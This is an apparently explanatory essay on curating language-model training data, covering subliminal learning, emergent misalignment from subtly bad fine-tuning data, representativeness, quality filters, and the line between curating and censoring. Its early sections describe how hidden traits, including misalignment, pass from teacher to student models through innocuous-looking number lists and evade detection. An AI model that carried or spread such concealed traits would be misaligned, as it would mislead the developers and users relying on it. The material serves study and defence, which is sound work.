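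In a later note, *megasilverfist's shortform*, the same researcher reported at least two distinct internal directions among models misaligned by different kinds of training data, though most of the comparisons relied on a single run each. Megasilverfist also planned to repeat the experiment with African American English and with autistic ways of speaking. If those also changed a model's behaviour, there would be a risk that the model had learned a stereotype along with the style.

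Harmless training material other than swearing can also have side effects. The forum post *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* lists a 2025 finding by Anders Woodruff that training on unpopular aesthetic preferences alone, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can cause misalignment.

### Subliminal learning

In the experiments so far, a reader could see the pattern in the training examples. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also learn a trait that its examples do not show, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to owls, they fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the numbers. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often. Code and written reasoning could also transmit traits, and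 those traits could include misalignment.

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 filtered number lists per teacher. As a control, they trained other students on numbers from a model with no such instruction. The effect appeared again in Qwen 2.5, an open model with seven billion parameters, and was stronger for politicians than for animals. Students of a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump mentioned him in about 78% of their answers, compared with 0.06% in the control.

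They also trained a simple classifier to tell the number lists of a teacher with a preference for pandas from those of the control. It scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.50, so a person reading the lists would have been very unlikely to notice the preference.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how the trait passes from teacher to student. Instructing the teacher to love owls shifts its activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student trained on those numbers can match them more closely by shifting its own activations in the same direction. Because the student began as a copy of the teacher, this shift also makes it love owls. Other models represent concepts differently, so training on the same numbers does not give them the trait. When Blank and colleagues reversed the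 student's shift in this direction, more than half of the trait disappeared.

Subliminal learning has limits. In van der Weijden and colleagues' tests, Ministral showed almost no effect, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. When they trained all the parameters of their open models, the effect disappeared.

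The effect also depended on the opening instructions. One student model that had picked up a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when the instructions were the same as in training and in 13% when there were none, compared with 9% before training. Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only with LoRA-style training. The original study's main experiments used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public, so it is unclear whether the same limit applied there.

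Pretraining adjusts all of a model's parameters, so these experiments give little reason to expect hidden preferences to spread through a web corpus. The risk is more plausible when a developer follows the common practice of fine-tuning a model on text written by a closely related model. In newer work, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) extends the effect beyond text, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

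### What reading the documents can miss

A curator who judges each document on its own can miss a harmful pattern. Subtly wrong advice about car maintenance looks like ordinary car advice, so a toxicity filter is unlikely to flag it. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment in models trained on health answers when a quarter of the answers were wrong, though for code the share had to reach three quarters. The surrounding text can matter as much as the document, since the same faulty program had different effects depending on who seemed to have asked for it.

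A filter can also remove text that seems likely to make models malicious but does little harm. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind misalignment. They found stories about villains, sarcastic opinion pieces and accounts of coercion, including first-person accounts of abuse. When they fine-tuned models on the human-written pages, lightly cleaned up and paired with suitable questions, the misalignment rate never exceeded 4.6%, and many of the answers were incoherent.

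When a language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, training on them produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, with far less incoherence. Random pages put through the same process produced 4.0% in the same model. The subject matter therefore contributed, but only when it took the form of an assistant's replies. Vetter and colleagues did not test removing the original pages from pretraining, where a story may have a different effect than in fine-tuning.

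A more reliable check is to train a model on the data and examine the model, though ordinary tests can still miss a problem. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. They could look for that feature because they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to expect. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out the same weakness in earlier methods for detecting subliminal learning, which require knowing the trait in advance.

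## What training data should be representative of

Curators can learn what a corpus teaches models by training a model on it and examining the result, but this doesn't settle what models ought to learn. A common answer is that training data should be "representative", but people who say this often don't specify what it should represent. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the word through more than a century of argument among statisticians and concludes that it "can rarely stand alone". It can mean typical, proportionate, or simply inclusive.

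### Four senses of the word

A corpus can be representative of the web, the people who speak a language, the range of views on a question, or the values a developer intends. Suppose a government proposes to make bicycle helmets compulsory. Some people oppose the law, some support it, and some want it only for children. The percentages in the table are invented.

| Representative of | What the corpus contains on the helmet law |
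|---|---|
| The web | 80% of pages against, 15% for, 5% for children only, because that is what people have posted |
| The speakers of the language | 40% against, 35% for, 25% for children only, as in an opinion survey |
| The range of views | All three positions, each argued well by people who hold it, in whatever shares |
| The developer's intended values | Mostly pages that argue politely and use true injury figures, whichever side they take |

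A random sample of web pages meets the first standard but fails the second, because in this example the law's opponents write far more than its supporters. The sample may fail the third if the few pages about the children-only version are jokes by people who reject it, and it fails the fourth if most of the pages are abusive. Correcting one failure doesn't necessarily correct the others. For example, a curator could meet the second standard by bringing the shares to 40, 35 and 25 percent, but still fail the fourth by using the rudest pages from each camp.

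In the fourth sense, a corpus represents the developer's values. A model matches the frequencies in its corpus, context by context, so a corpus is representative in this sense when the behavior the developer wants is common in the kinds of context where people will use the model. Those values may include opinions, or they may be limited to manners, honesty and care.

These senses also give different targets for real corpora. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai and colleagues, 2022) compared the languages in the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with those on the web and in the world. English made up 93% of the training data and 44.9% of the web, but it was the first language of only about 5% of people. Training on the whole web would still not have made the data match the world's speakers, because only about half of the world's population was online.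 In Africa, 37% of men and 20% of women used the internet.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S et al., 2025) tests whether models' political answers follow their training data or public opinion. It uses 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. Pollsters had asked at least 1,500 people about each case. In a case about whether states could ban in-person worship during the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, 53.6% of respondents agreed with the court, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

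The researchers searched five public corpora for documents about each case and had a language model score how strongly each document supported the ruling. They then put the survey questions to eight models. Only two, both early Olmo models, had been trained on exactly the corpus the researchers examined, and their answers correlated with its leanings at 0.57 and 0.63. Most of the eight models showed no significant correlation with the public as a whole or with either party's voters. Llama 3 70B was an exception, correlating with Democratic respondents (0.48) almost as strongly as with a corpus similar to its own (0.53). A model can therefore reflect its corpus quite closely without reflecting the public.

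No corpus could satisfy every reasonable demand for representativeness. In the 1890s the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed surveying a sample that would be an "approximate miniature" of the population. Chasalow and Levy explain that a perfect miniature is impossible because people have endlessly many traits and the sample would have to reproduce every combination of them. Somebody has to decide which traits matter, and ideals influence that decision even when nobody states them.

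Their example is *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, by Helen and Robert Lynd. The Lynds wanted a city as representative as possible of American life, but they chose one with few Black or foreign-born residents, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city. They also left Black pupils' answers out of a summary of their school survey. Readers took the book as a portrait of the whole country. A developer who claims to represent intended values at least admits to having an ideal, so other people can ask what it is.

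### Turning a target into weights

The target distribution is the mix of text a curator wants the corpus to have, as opposed to the mix in the source. Once the curator has divided the source into kinds of text and decided how much of each to have, the weight of each kind is

weight = target share / source share

Suppose that 90% of the documents in a source are casual and 10% are formal, and that the curator wants 70% and 30%. The weight for casual text is 0.70 / 0.90, or about 0.78, and the weight for formal text is 0.30 / 0.10, or 3. In a source of a million documents of equal length, the 900,000 casual documents would then count as 700,000, and the 100,000 formal documents would count as 300,000.

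| Register | Source share | Target share | Weight | Documents before | Documents after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 90% | 70% | 0.78 | 900,000 | 700,000 |
| Formal | 10% | 30% | 3 | 100,000 | 300,000 |

The curator keeps a random 78% of the casual documents and includes each formal one three times. A larger source would make the repeats unnecessary. From ten million documents in the same proportions, the curator could pick 700,000 of the nine million casual ones and 300,000 of the one million formal ones.

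Removing a kind of text entirely is an extreme case of reweighting, in which its target share, and therefore its weight, is zero. At the other extreme, if the source contains no text of a kind the curator wants, the formula divides by zero. Someone then has to write the text, as OpenAI researchers did in a 2021 project called PALMS.

Reweighting changes how much of each kind of text is in the training data, but not how people write within each kind. Suppose that after the words "This printer is", casual writers swear 11% of the time and formal writers 1%. Giving casual text less weight could lower the overall rate from 10% to 8%. But a model that can recognise casual writing from the context will still produce a swear word 11% of the time there. To lower that rate, the curator has to split the casual category and give its ruder part less weight.

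Weighting documents by one trait also weights the other traits those documents tend to share. If lawyers wrote most of the formal documents, tripling the formal share triples the lawyers' share, including their opinions.

Developers often choose the target based on test scores. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. Like the Olmo team, they used very small models to predict the best mix, in this case using 512 models to find a mix for each of two tests. The best mix for MMLU, a set of exam questions from many fields, had much more science and academic writing than the web. The best mix for HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations, had more pages about homes, hobbies and fashion, and many more tutorials.

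The group then chose data to suit both tests at once. They selected 29 billion tokens from a pool of 200 billion and capped any increase in a category's share at 6.5 times, so that no kind of text would run out. A one-billion-parameter model trained on this selection averaged 54.6% over nine tests, compared with 51.6% for one trained on the unadjusted mix. The gain is real, but the corpus represents the demands of those two tests, which fits none of the four senses above.

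### Quality as a stand-in for value

Few developers write down a full target distribution. Many use a quality classifier instead. To train one, a curator collects a reference set of texts considered good and a random sample of ordinary web pages, and a program learns to tell them apart. The trained classifier then scores every page in the crawl by how closely it resembles the reference set, and the curator keeps the highest-scoring pages. The choice of reference texts determines what counts as quality, so no one has to define it explicitly.

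In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined what such a choice can favour by rebuilding GPT-3's quality filter from OpenAI's description. Their reference set was Wikipedia, a collection of books, and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Their ordinary text came from Common Crawl. The classifier told the two apart 91.7% of the time.

They then applied it to 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 US high-school newspapers. Student articles were useful because the researchers could link each newspaper to public data about its school and neighbourhood. Articles tended to score higher if the school was large and in a city, and if the local adults were better educated and owned more expensive homes.

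Each effect was modest on its own. With the other factors held constant, the average score rose by one percentage point for every 14-point increase in the urban share of the population, 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees, or doubling of home values. Together, the effects made a large difference between rich, educated cities and poor rural areas, although the full set of factors explained only 14% of the variation among schools.

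The filter's scores also varied with subject and style. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food, and pieces that used "I" or "you" scored about five points lower. These differences might be acceptable if the scores also tracked something readers value, but Gururangan and colleagues found little sign of that. Reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores. Scores for essays from an English-language exam were much more closely related to the essay question than to the examiners' mark. Among books, prizewinning plays and poetry scored lower than fan fiction. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that "there is no truly general-purpose corpus".

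That filter is now old, and its exact biases need not carry over to newer ones. FineWeb-Edu, for instance, relies on a language model's ratings of how educational a page is. But each newer filter also depends on somebody's examples or instructions, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* cites the definition of quality filters as one way developers' own values enter a model. (Word lists can have a social bias too, as C4's did against some dialects.)

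Quality filters also work differently from how their name suggests. If a classifier is trained on equal amounts of reference and web text, its ideal score for a document is

score = p(reference) / ( p(reference) + p(web) )

where each p is the probability of finding that document in the collection. Dividing the score by one minus the score gives p(reference) / p(web). This is the reweighting formula again, with the reference set as the target. A curator who used these ratios as weights would get a corpus that resembles the reference set.

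A quality filter applies a cut-off to the same ratio. Suppose the reference set is 70% casual and 30% formal, and the web is 90% casual and 10% formal. The ratios are again 0.78 for casual text and 3 for formal text. A filter that keeps everything with a ratio above 1 keeps only formal text, even though most of the reference set was casual.

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) found this effect in trained models. Using several reference sets, they trained models with 350 million parameters on web text, keeping a smaller and smaller share of the top-scoring pages. Test scores generally rose as the filter became stricter, but the models usually got better at predicting the reference set at first and then got worse. With two of the reference sets, strict filtering left them worse at it than a model trained on unfiltered text.

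When the researchers split one reference set into tenths by score, stricter filtering made the highest-scoring tenth easier to predict and the lowest-scoring tenth much harder. The filter works mainly by rejecting text that looks like the ordinary web, including part of the reference set. Rejecting it seems useful, since training on filtered web text could beat training on the reference set, even when that set was large enough. Using the ratios as weights made models better at predicting the reference set but did not produce the same gain on tests.

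The result from Nait Saada and colleagues should worry anyone who hopes to filter for values in this way, although they did not study values themselves. A developer could fill a reference set with honest, considerate writing and keep the web pages that score highest. Those pages might differ from the average web page but only loosely resemble the examples.

Wettig and colleagues found that much of the benefit of FineWeb-Edu's filter comes from changing the mix of topics and formats. When they copied that mix but chose pages at random within each category, they got 84% of the filter's gain in average test score. The same method got only 35% of the gain from DCLM's filter, another popular one, so that filter depends more on which pages it picks within a category.

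FineWeb-Edu's filter also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text. Perplexity, which rises with the loss, went from 12.1 to 14.7 on web pages the model had not seen, while average test accuracy rose from 51.6% to 54.2%. On one of the tests, HellaSwag, the model trained on filtered text did worse than the one trained on unfiltered text. So whether the filtered corpus was better depended on what the researchers wanted it for.

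### When unfiltered text wins

If quality filters mainly remove noise, a model that could cope with noise might not need them. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this idea in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. The title alludes to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that simple methods that make better use of computing power eventually outperform methods built on human expertise.

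Most comparisons of filters use a fixed computing budget. Mohri and colleagues instead asked which text gives the best model when computing power is no constraint. They drew a random pool of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Requires common English words | 50.4% |
| Removes repetitive pages | 45.3% |
| Keeps English only | 28.2% |
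| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus removal of copies and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

They trained models of several sizes on each version and on the whole pool, for increasingly long runs, repeating the text when necessary. Their main measure was average loss on three other collections: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic texts called Cosmopedia.

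For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, results from the unfiltered pool showed no sign of catching up with those from the four milder filters. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered pool eventually gave better results than all five filters, and larger models needed less training to reach that point.

The group also deliberately added junk to the pool. Small models performed worse, but larger ones performed almost as well as they did without the junk, even when it was random strings of letters. Documents with their words shuffled improved a 330-million-parameter model after enough training, in all but the most extreme mixture. Mohri and colleagues point out that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris".

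The study's models ranged from 15 million to seven billion parameters, and its pools from 0.67 to 10 billion tokens. On the larger pools, the researchers compared unfiltered text only with RefinedWeb. For a model with one billion parameters, unfiltered text outperformed filtered text after about one pass through the 670-million-token pool, but only after about ten passes through the 10-billion-token pool. For an 80-million-parameter model, unfiltered text never outperformed filtered text on the largest pool.

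From these results they projected that, for a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered data would beat RefinedWeb once training used about 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run they cite and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. The figure is very uncertain, partly because the projection extends the results to a pool 24,000 times larger than any they tested.

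The study weakens the argument that filtering makes models more capable. It suggests that filtering is useful when computing power is scarce, because it saves some, but becomes a disadvantage once a developer has enough. Mohri and colleagues left out post-training and synthetic data, either of which could change the result.

The argument from values is unaffected, because the loss does not measure values. A model that also swears in forum posts has the same loss on office email as one that has never seen a forum. The test collections in this study are similarly clean (C4, for instance, was filtered with a word blocklist). A model could therefore do very well on them and still have learned every slur and cruel habit in the unfiltered pool, which it could reproduce in a context that makes such text likely.

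Mohri and colleagues' explanation of their result supports this reading. They suggest that a large model can process bad text with parts of itself that do not interfere with the rest. If so, the model has learned the bad text and stored it separately.

The researchers expect text that looks good but is wrong, such as many sentences naming Copenhagen as the capital of France, to harm models of any size. A model cannot distinguish these sentences from accurate ones because nothing in the context marks them as false. The researchers found few examples in the crawl. For four school and university subjects, documents that supported the right answer to an exam question outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least ten to one. But they checked only facts, and the subtly bad advice that made models broadly misaligned in earlier experiments would also look good and be wrong. So might a prejudice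 expressed in calm, well-edited prose.

The case for curating by values has to rest on evidence of how models behave. Tice and colleagues provide such evidence by comparing corpora with different text about AI systems and measuring the choices models made after training on them.

### Whose values

Training on the web's existing mix of text is still a choice of values, because models pick up the leanings of their training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled documents from six public training sets used for three families of open models. Language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the pretraining and midtraining sets, only about 5% of documents leaned left or right. Among those, there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In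 two sets used for post-training, the ratios were about 4.5 and 6.3 to one. The labelling missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the real ratios may be higher.

The researchers then asked the models about 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as whether childcare should be free for at least three days a week, and grouped the answers into eight policy issues. The positions in the models' answers correlated with those in their training documents at 0.88 on average. The correlation was about 0.91 for the Olmo 3 base model, before any post-training. But each correlation is based on only eight issues, and for one model, Pythia, it was not statistically significant. The correlations also don't prove that the documents caused the answers.

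Filtering does not seem to have created this lean. The four pretraining and midtraining sets leaned the same way on all eight issues even though their makers had filtered them differently, and the two least curated sets had the highest ratios of left to right. Ordinary quality filtering also did little to remove the lean.

Whether a two-to-one ratio is a fault depends on what the data is meant to represent. The ratio may reflect the web accurately but not voters, though both sides are present in any case. Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document what is in the data so that people can trace a model's leanings to their source. They do not call for equal shares, arguing that giving every opinion the same room could mean including defenses of Nazism.

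Models have cultural leanings as well. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier comparison of five GPT models with international surveys found that the models' values were close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares three leading models' advice on personal dilemmas with survey answers from ten countries. On average, the advice was more individualist than the survey answers, and the gap was largest for Nigeria.

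For Japan, by contrast, the models' advice was less individualist than the views of Japanese respondents, which the study attributes to traditional stereotypes of the country. This is a risk of learning about people from text, since what others have written about a group may differ from what its members think.

Adding text in a group's language may not solve the problem. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which sixteen models, some trained only on Arabic, often preferred items associated with Western culture in explicitly Arab settings. That study traced part of the bias to the training text, and found that Arabic Wikipedia leaned furthest towards the West of the Arabic sources it examined. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) warns that lightly curated web text can also entrench existing cultural biases unless something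 counterbalances them. A government can also increase its own share of the corpus by publishing a lot online.

Pretraining text is not the only source of these leanings. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes post-training as decisive in shaping the views a model expresses. The evidence is mixed. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' political answers and their post-training data, while Ceron and colleagues found correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. According to *Value Drifts* (2025), it is still largely unclear at which stage of post-training models acquire particular values.

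There is also no set of values on which everyone agrees. Johnson and colleagues favour moral value pluralism, the view that there are many real values, which can conflict, and that none ranks above all the rest. Unlike relativists, pluralists can still reject some positions, such as hate speech. Pluralism gives a developer a reason to include many groups' writing, but it does not determine what share of the training data each group should have.

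At present, a small number of engineers usually decide what the data should represent. Xu and colleagues cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who compares this work to that of the religious authorities who chose which texts belonged in scripture. They recommend that developers publish a datasheet for each corpus, listing its sources, filters and known biases, and that laws require independent audits. Outsiders could then dispute the choice of what to represent, which is hard when a developer says only that its data are high quality.

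## The difference between curating and censoring

Curating and censoring can leave the same text out of a corpus, so any difference between them must lie elsewhere, such as in the reason for leaving the text out or the effect on the people who would have used it. Librarians faced this problem long before language models existed, because libraries also have to leave out most of what people publish. Their best-known answer is a 1953 article by Lester Asheim, *Not Censorship But Selection*.

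### Three ways to be refused a novel

Asheim imagines a library patron who cannot borrow James Joyce's *Ulysses*. US customs may have barred the book from the country, as it did until a court cleared the novel in 1933. A local pressure group may have forced the library to remove it, or the librarian may have decided not to buy it. In each case, somebody else's decision keeps the patron from the book. Librarians call their own decision selection and the other two censorship, and Asheim admits that this looks like people keeping the flattering word for themselves.

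Legal force does not distinguish censoring from curating. Customs officers have it and librarians don't, but a pressure group can censor without it. Breadth of control doesn't distinguish them either. A librarian decides for one library while a pressure group wants to decide for the whole town, but in many small towns the library is the only real source of books. If breadth were the test, a small-town library that passed over an expensive scholarly book would be censoring, and a big-city library that rejected a book of minority political opinion would not. Asheim suspects that most people would say the reverse.

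Librarians can also cite a lack of space and money, since no library can hold everything. Asheim considers this true but incomplete, because librarians would refuse some books even with unlimited funds.

The standards librarians cite do not distinguish curating from censoring either, because censors cite the same ones. Asheim discusses four: the author's sincerity, literary quality, the likely effect on readers, and the customs of the community. People tend to find an author sincere, and a book well written, when they agree with it. In 1953 there were no solid studies of how books affect readers, so anyone could claim that a book was harmful. A librarian who always followed local custom would have turned away most of the classics when they were new.

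Asheim concludes that selectors and censors differ in how they apply their standards, just as a surgeon and a sadist differ even when both remove a leg. A selector looks for reasons to keep a book, while a censor looks for reasons to reject it. A selector judges the whole work, while a censor may condemn it for a passage or a word, so that "four letters have outweighed five hundred pages". A selector also judges the book by its contents and ignores the author's nationality, politics and private life. Selectors presume that people should be free to think and read for themselves, while censors want to protect people from what they read.

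### Testing the four marks

Asheim considers looking for reasons to keep a text the most important mark of curating. In *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace* (2002), Pinnell-Stevens applied this test to the filtering software that some libraries had installed on public computers, and called its use censorship. The software searched for objectionable sites instead of valuable ones, and its makers kept the list of blocked sites secret, so librarians could not review what they were excluding.

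Whether someone looks for merit or for reasons to reject doesn't reliably separate curating from censoring. A spam filter only looks for reasons to reject, yet hardly anyone thinks that removing spam is censorship. And the historian Robert Darnton found that official censors were often as eager to certify brilliant books as to stop offensive ones.

The distinction between keeping and rejecting can disappear in an automatic filter. If a classifier scores every page, "keep the best 60%" and "reject the worst 40%" select the same pages. Asheim's distinction then depends on whether a text's merits can outweigh its faults. A blocklist doesn't allow this, because one listed word removes a page however good the rest is. A filter that weighs usefulness against abuse could keep a bicycle-repair thread despite its swearing.

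Judging the whole work guards against misunderstanding, such as mistaking a villain's speech for the author's opinion. But a hostile reader can understand a book perfectly and still ban it for its thesis. Judging only a part can be harmless, as when a curator deletes a home address from a page.

Librarians do consider the author. The sample policy in the American Library Association's *Selection Criteria* (2018) includes the author's reputation, skill and purpose among its criteria, but forbids excluding works solely on political, religious or ideological grounds. Even Asheim accepts the author's presumed intent as a valid standard. Osburn (1990) points out in *Impact of Collection Management Practices on Intellectual Freedom* that the usual selection criteria, including author, publisher and national origin, could also be grounds for censorship.

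A curator who prefers a hospital's page about a drug to an anonymous seller's is also judging the source. Judging the source is reasonable when it is evidence of the text's reliability, but suspicious when the curator would have accepted the same words from anyone else.

The presumption of liberty is the hardest mark to use as a test, because people can profess it without acting on it. In the late 1950s, the sociologist Marjorie Fiske led a study of book selection in California, with 204 interviews in 26 communities. *The Fiske Report* (In the Library with the Lead Pipe, 2010) recounts that close to half of the librarians expressed firm belief in the freedom to read. Yet nearly two-thirds of those who helped choose books reported deciding not to buy a book because it or its author was controversial, and nearly a fifth habitually avoided such material. They seldom spoke of censorship, preferring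 to say that books had to be "suitable" or in "good taste".

Asheim reviewed the study and suggested that Fiske had overlooked improvements in the training of younger librarians. He also acknowledged that communities and employers might have worn down the older ones. Either explanation may be right, but under both, librarians' practice still differed from their principles.

Asheim had said from the start that we must check claims about motive against actions. In *Censorship and Selection*, Bixler (1956) proposed using the collection itself as evidence. This check is practical for a corpus because a program can count what a filter removed. The count is evidence about motive, but it isn't enough on its own. A corpus may lean to one side because more people on that side write for the web, as Ceron and colleagues' comparison of differently filtered corpora suggested. The count also reveals exclusions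 that nobody intended.

### Is all selection censorship?

Morris Ernst and William Seagle, whom Asheim quotes, suspected librarians of using limited budgets as a pretext. In *To the Pure*, their book on obscenity and censorship, they wrote that a librarian "often has the plausible excuse" of limited funds, and that the books chosen tend to be the wholesome ones. A developer with limited computing power has the same excuse. If a text was left out for lack of room, the texts included should be better by the curator's own stated standard, so if they are worse but tamer, the shortage was not the reason.

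Other critics reject the distinction altogether and see censorship wherever somebody selects information before it reaches an audience. In *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, Wang and Göksel apply this view to language models. They argue that a government or company censors whenever it deliberately keeps particular content out of an information system, and they count filtering training data among the main ways of doing so. They do not claim that censorship is always wrong, but they object that a word like "alignment" sounds good whatever a company does, and so draws attention away from the company's power and from the governments that can pressure it. They add that outsiders can hardly verify what a developer filtered, because retraining a large model costs too much.

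The philosopher J. P. Messina replies to the broad view in *Private Censorship*. If censoring means intentionally preventing someone from expressing or accessing an idea, or making it burdensome to do so, then a teacher who makes students raise their hands is a censor, and so is every editor who rejects an article. It would then be hard to see why anyone should care about censorship.

Messina starts from cases that nearly everyone would call censorship, such as North Korea's control of the press and the burning of "anti-German" books by students in 1933. Based on the reasons these cases share, Messina defines censorship as the attempt to suppress expressive content because it is dangerous, threatens moral, political or religious orthodoxy, or harms the suppressor's material interests. By this definition, an editor who drops an article to please an advertiser is censoring, but one who drops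 it to make room for a better article is not. Darnton's literary-minded officials did two jobs, only one of which counts as censoring under this definition.

Messina's definition covers companies as well as governments, and it leaves open whether an act of censorship is wrong. A developer who removes bomb-making instructions to keep them from users is censoring by this definition, though few people would object. Removing profanity so that an assistant will not swear at customers is different, because the developer is not trying to keep swear words from people who already know them.

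A definition that depends on reasons can miss unintended harm. Jansen's *Ambiguities and Imperatives of Market Censorship* (2010) describes how media companies routinely filter out ideas that seem unlikely to make money or that conflict with corporate values. There may be no identifiable censor, and the companies present the result as what consumers chose. Jansen objects to calling this "self-censorship", because a multinational conglomerate is not a self. Quality filters can work similarly. The GPT-3 filter that Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt gave lower scores to student newspapers from poor rural areas, though nobody designed it to do so. Whether or not such effects count as censorship, a curator who discovers them has a reason to correct them.

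Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that the methods are neutral. The same filter can remove bomb recipes or accounts of a historical event, depending on who chooses the target. They concede that societies disagree about many cases, and they reserve "misuse" for two clear kinds: uses that violate internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression and access to information, and uses that serve the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor appeal it.

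A curator has the power to censor. In disputes about training data, censoring means removing a text, or making its kind too rare for a model to learn from, because of the viewpoint it expresses and to keep that viewpoint from other people. The amount removed does not matter, so a filter can discard billions of spam pages without censoring anyone. Deleting even a single essay may be censorship if it is done for this reason. Maini and colleagues use the word differently when they write of the difficulty of filtering without "over-censoring" informative text, as if censoring meant excessive filtering.

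### Topic, viewpoint and manner

This definition separates a text's viewpoint from its topic and its manner. Military conscription is a topic. The claim that the government should abolish conscription is a viewpoint, since people dispute it. The manner is how the text is written, such as calmly, sarcastically or with a lot of swearing.

A curator who removes every page about conscription applies the same rule to supporters and opponents, but the omission tends to favour people who are content with the present law, and a model trained on nothing about conscription cannot explain either side. Removing only the pages against conscription is filtering by viewpoint, while removing only the profane pages is filtering by manner. A curator who filters by manner should keep a polite argument against conscription and remove a profane argument for it.

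Some filters are meant to separate manner from message. *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails* describes WordFilter, Kazemi's word list for programs that generate text. The list contains slurs and words such as "lunatic", but leaves out ordinary sexual and scatological swearing. Kazemi does not consider vulgarity offensive in itself and wants mainly to prevent accidental hate speech. The separation is imperfect, because a slur is a way of speaking that also expresses contempt for a group.

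Filters can also select documents by their message instead of by particular words. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) wrote short "trigger phrases" that expressed harmful views. They used a language model to calculate how likely a trigger phrase was to follow each document in a web corpus, and used this probability to decide which documents to remove. A politely written racist essay can make a racist sentence likely, so this method can catch pages that a list of swear words would miss. Models trained on the filtered text were less likely to produce harmful text and did slightly worse on standard language tests, perhaps partly because some of those tests contained hate speech.

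Ngo and colleagues suggest that other researchers could choose phrases that reflect their own values. The method would work just as well with the phrase "conscription is wrong". The calculation is the same for hatred as for an ordinary political opinion, so the moral judgment lies entirely in the choice of phrases.

### When banning words suppresses ideas

If an opinion were fully separable from the way it is expressed, removing profanity would not favor one opinion over another. The US Supreme Court considered a related claim in *Cohen v. California* (1971). Paul Robert Cohen wore a jacket with the words "Fuck the Draft" in a Los Angeles courthouse, and California convicted him of disturbing the peace. The Court reversed the conviction 5–4.

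In the majority opinion, Justice John Marshall Harlan found that the state was punishing Cohen only for his words, not for any separate conduct. The conviction could therefore stand only if the words fell into a category of speech that the law does not protect. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Cohen v. California*, Harlan held that they were not obscene, because they were not erotic. He also found that they were not "fighting words", because no one present could reasonably have taken them as a personal insult.

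The opinion's more general reasoning bears on filters. Teaching American History's *Cohen v. California* summarises three of its points. What counts as offensive is subjective, since "one man's vulgarity is another's lyric". A government that bans particular words risks suppressing ideas too, or may use the ban as a guise for doing so. Words also express emotion as well as ideas, and the emotion deserves protection too. "I respectfully disagree with the draft" would have expressed Cohen's position but not how strongly he held it.

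A filter could shift the balance of opinion in a corpus even if its rule doesn't mention the topic. Suppose a corpus has 5,000 pages for conscription and 5,000 against. The opponents are angrier and swear on 20% of their pages, while the supporters swear on 5%. Removing every profane page leaves 4,000 pages against and 4,750 for, so the opponents' share falls from 50% to about 46%.

The curator could restore the balance by counting each remaining page against conscription about 1.19 times (4,750 / 4,000). But every opponent left in the corpus would still be calm, so a model trained on it would learn that people oppose conscription without much anger. Rewriting the profane pages in polite language would have the same drawback. Labeling the strong language instead would preserve the anger, but the model could still learn the profanity.

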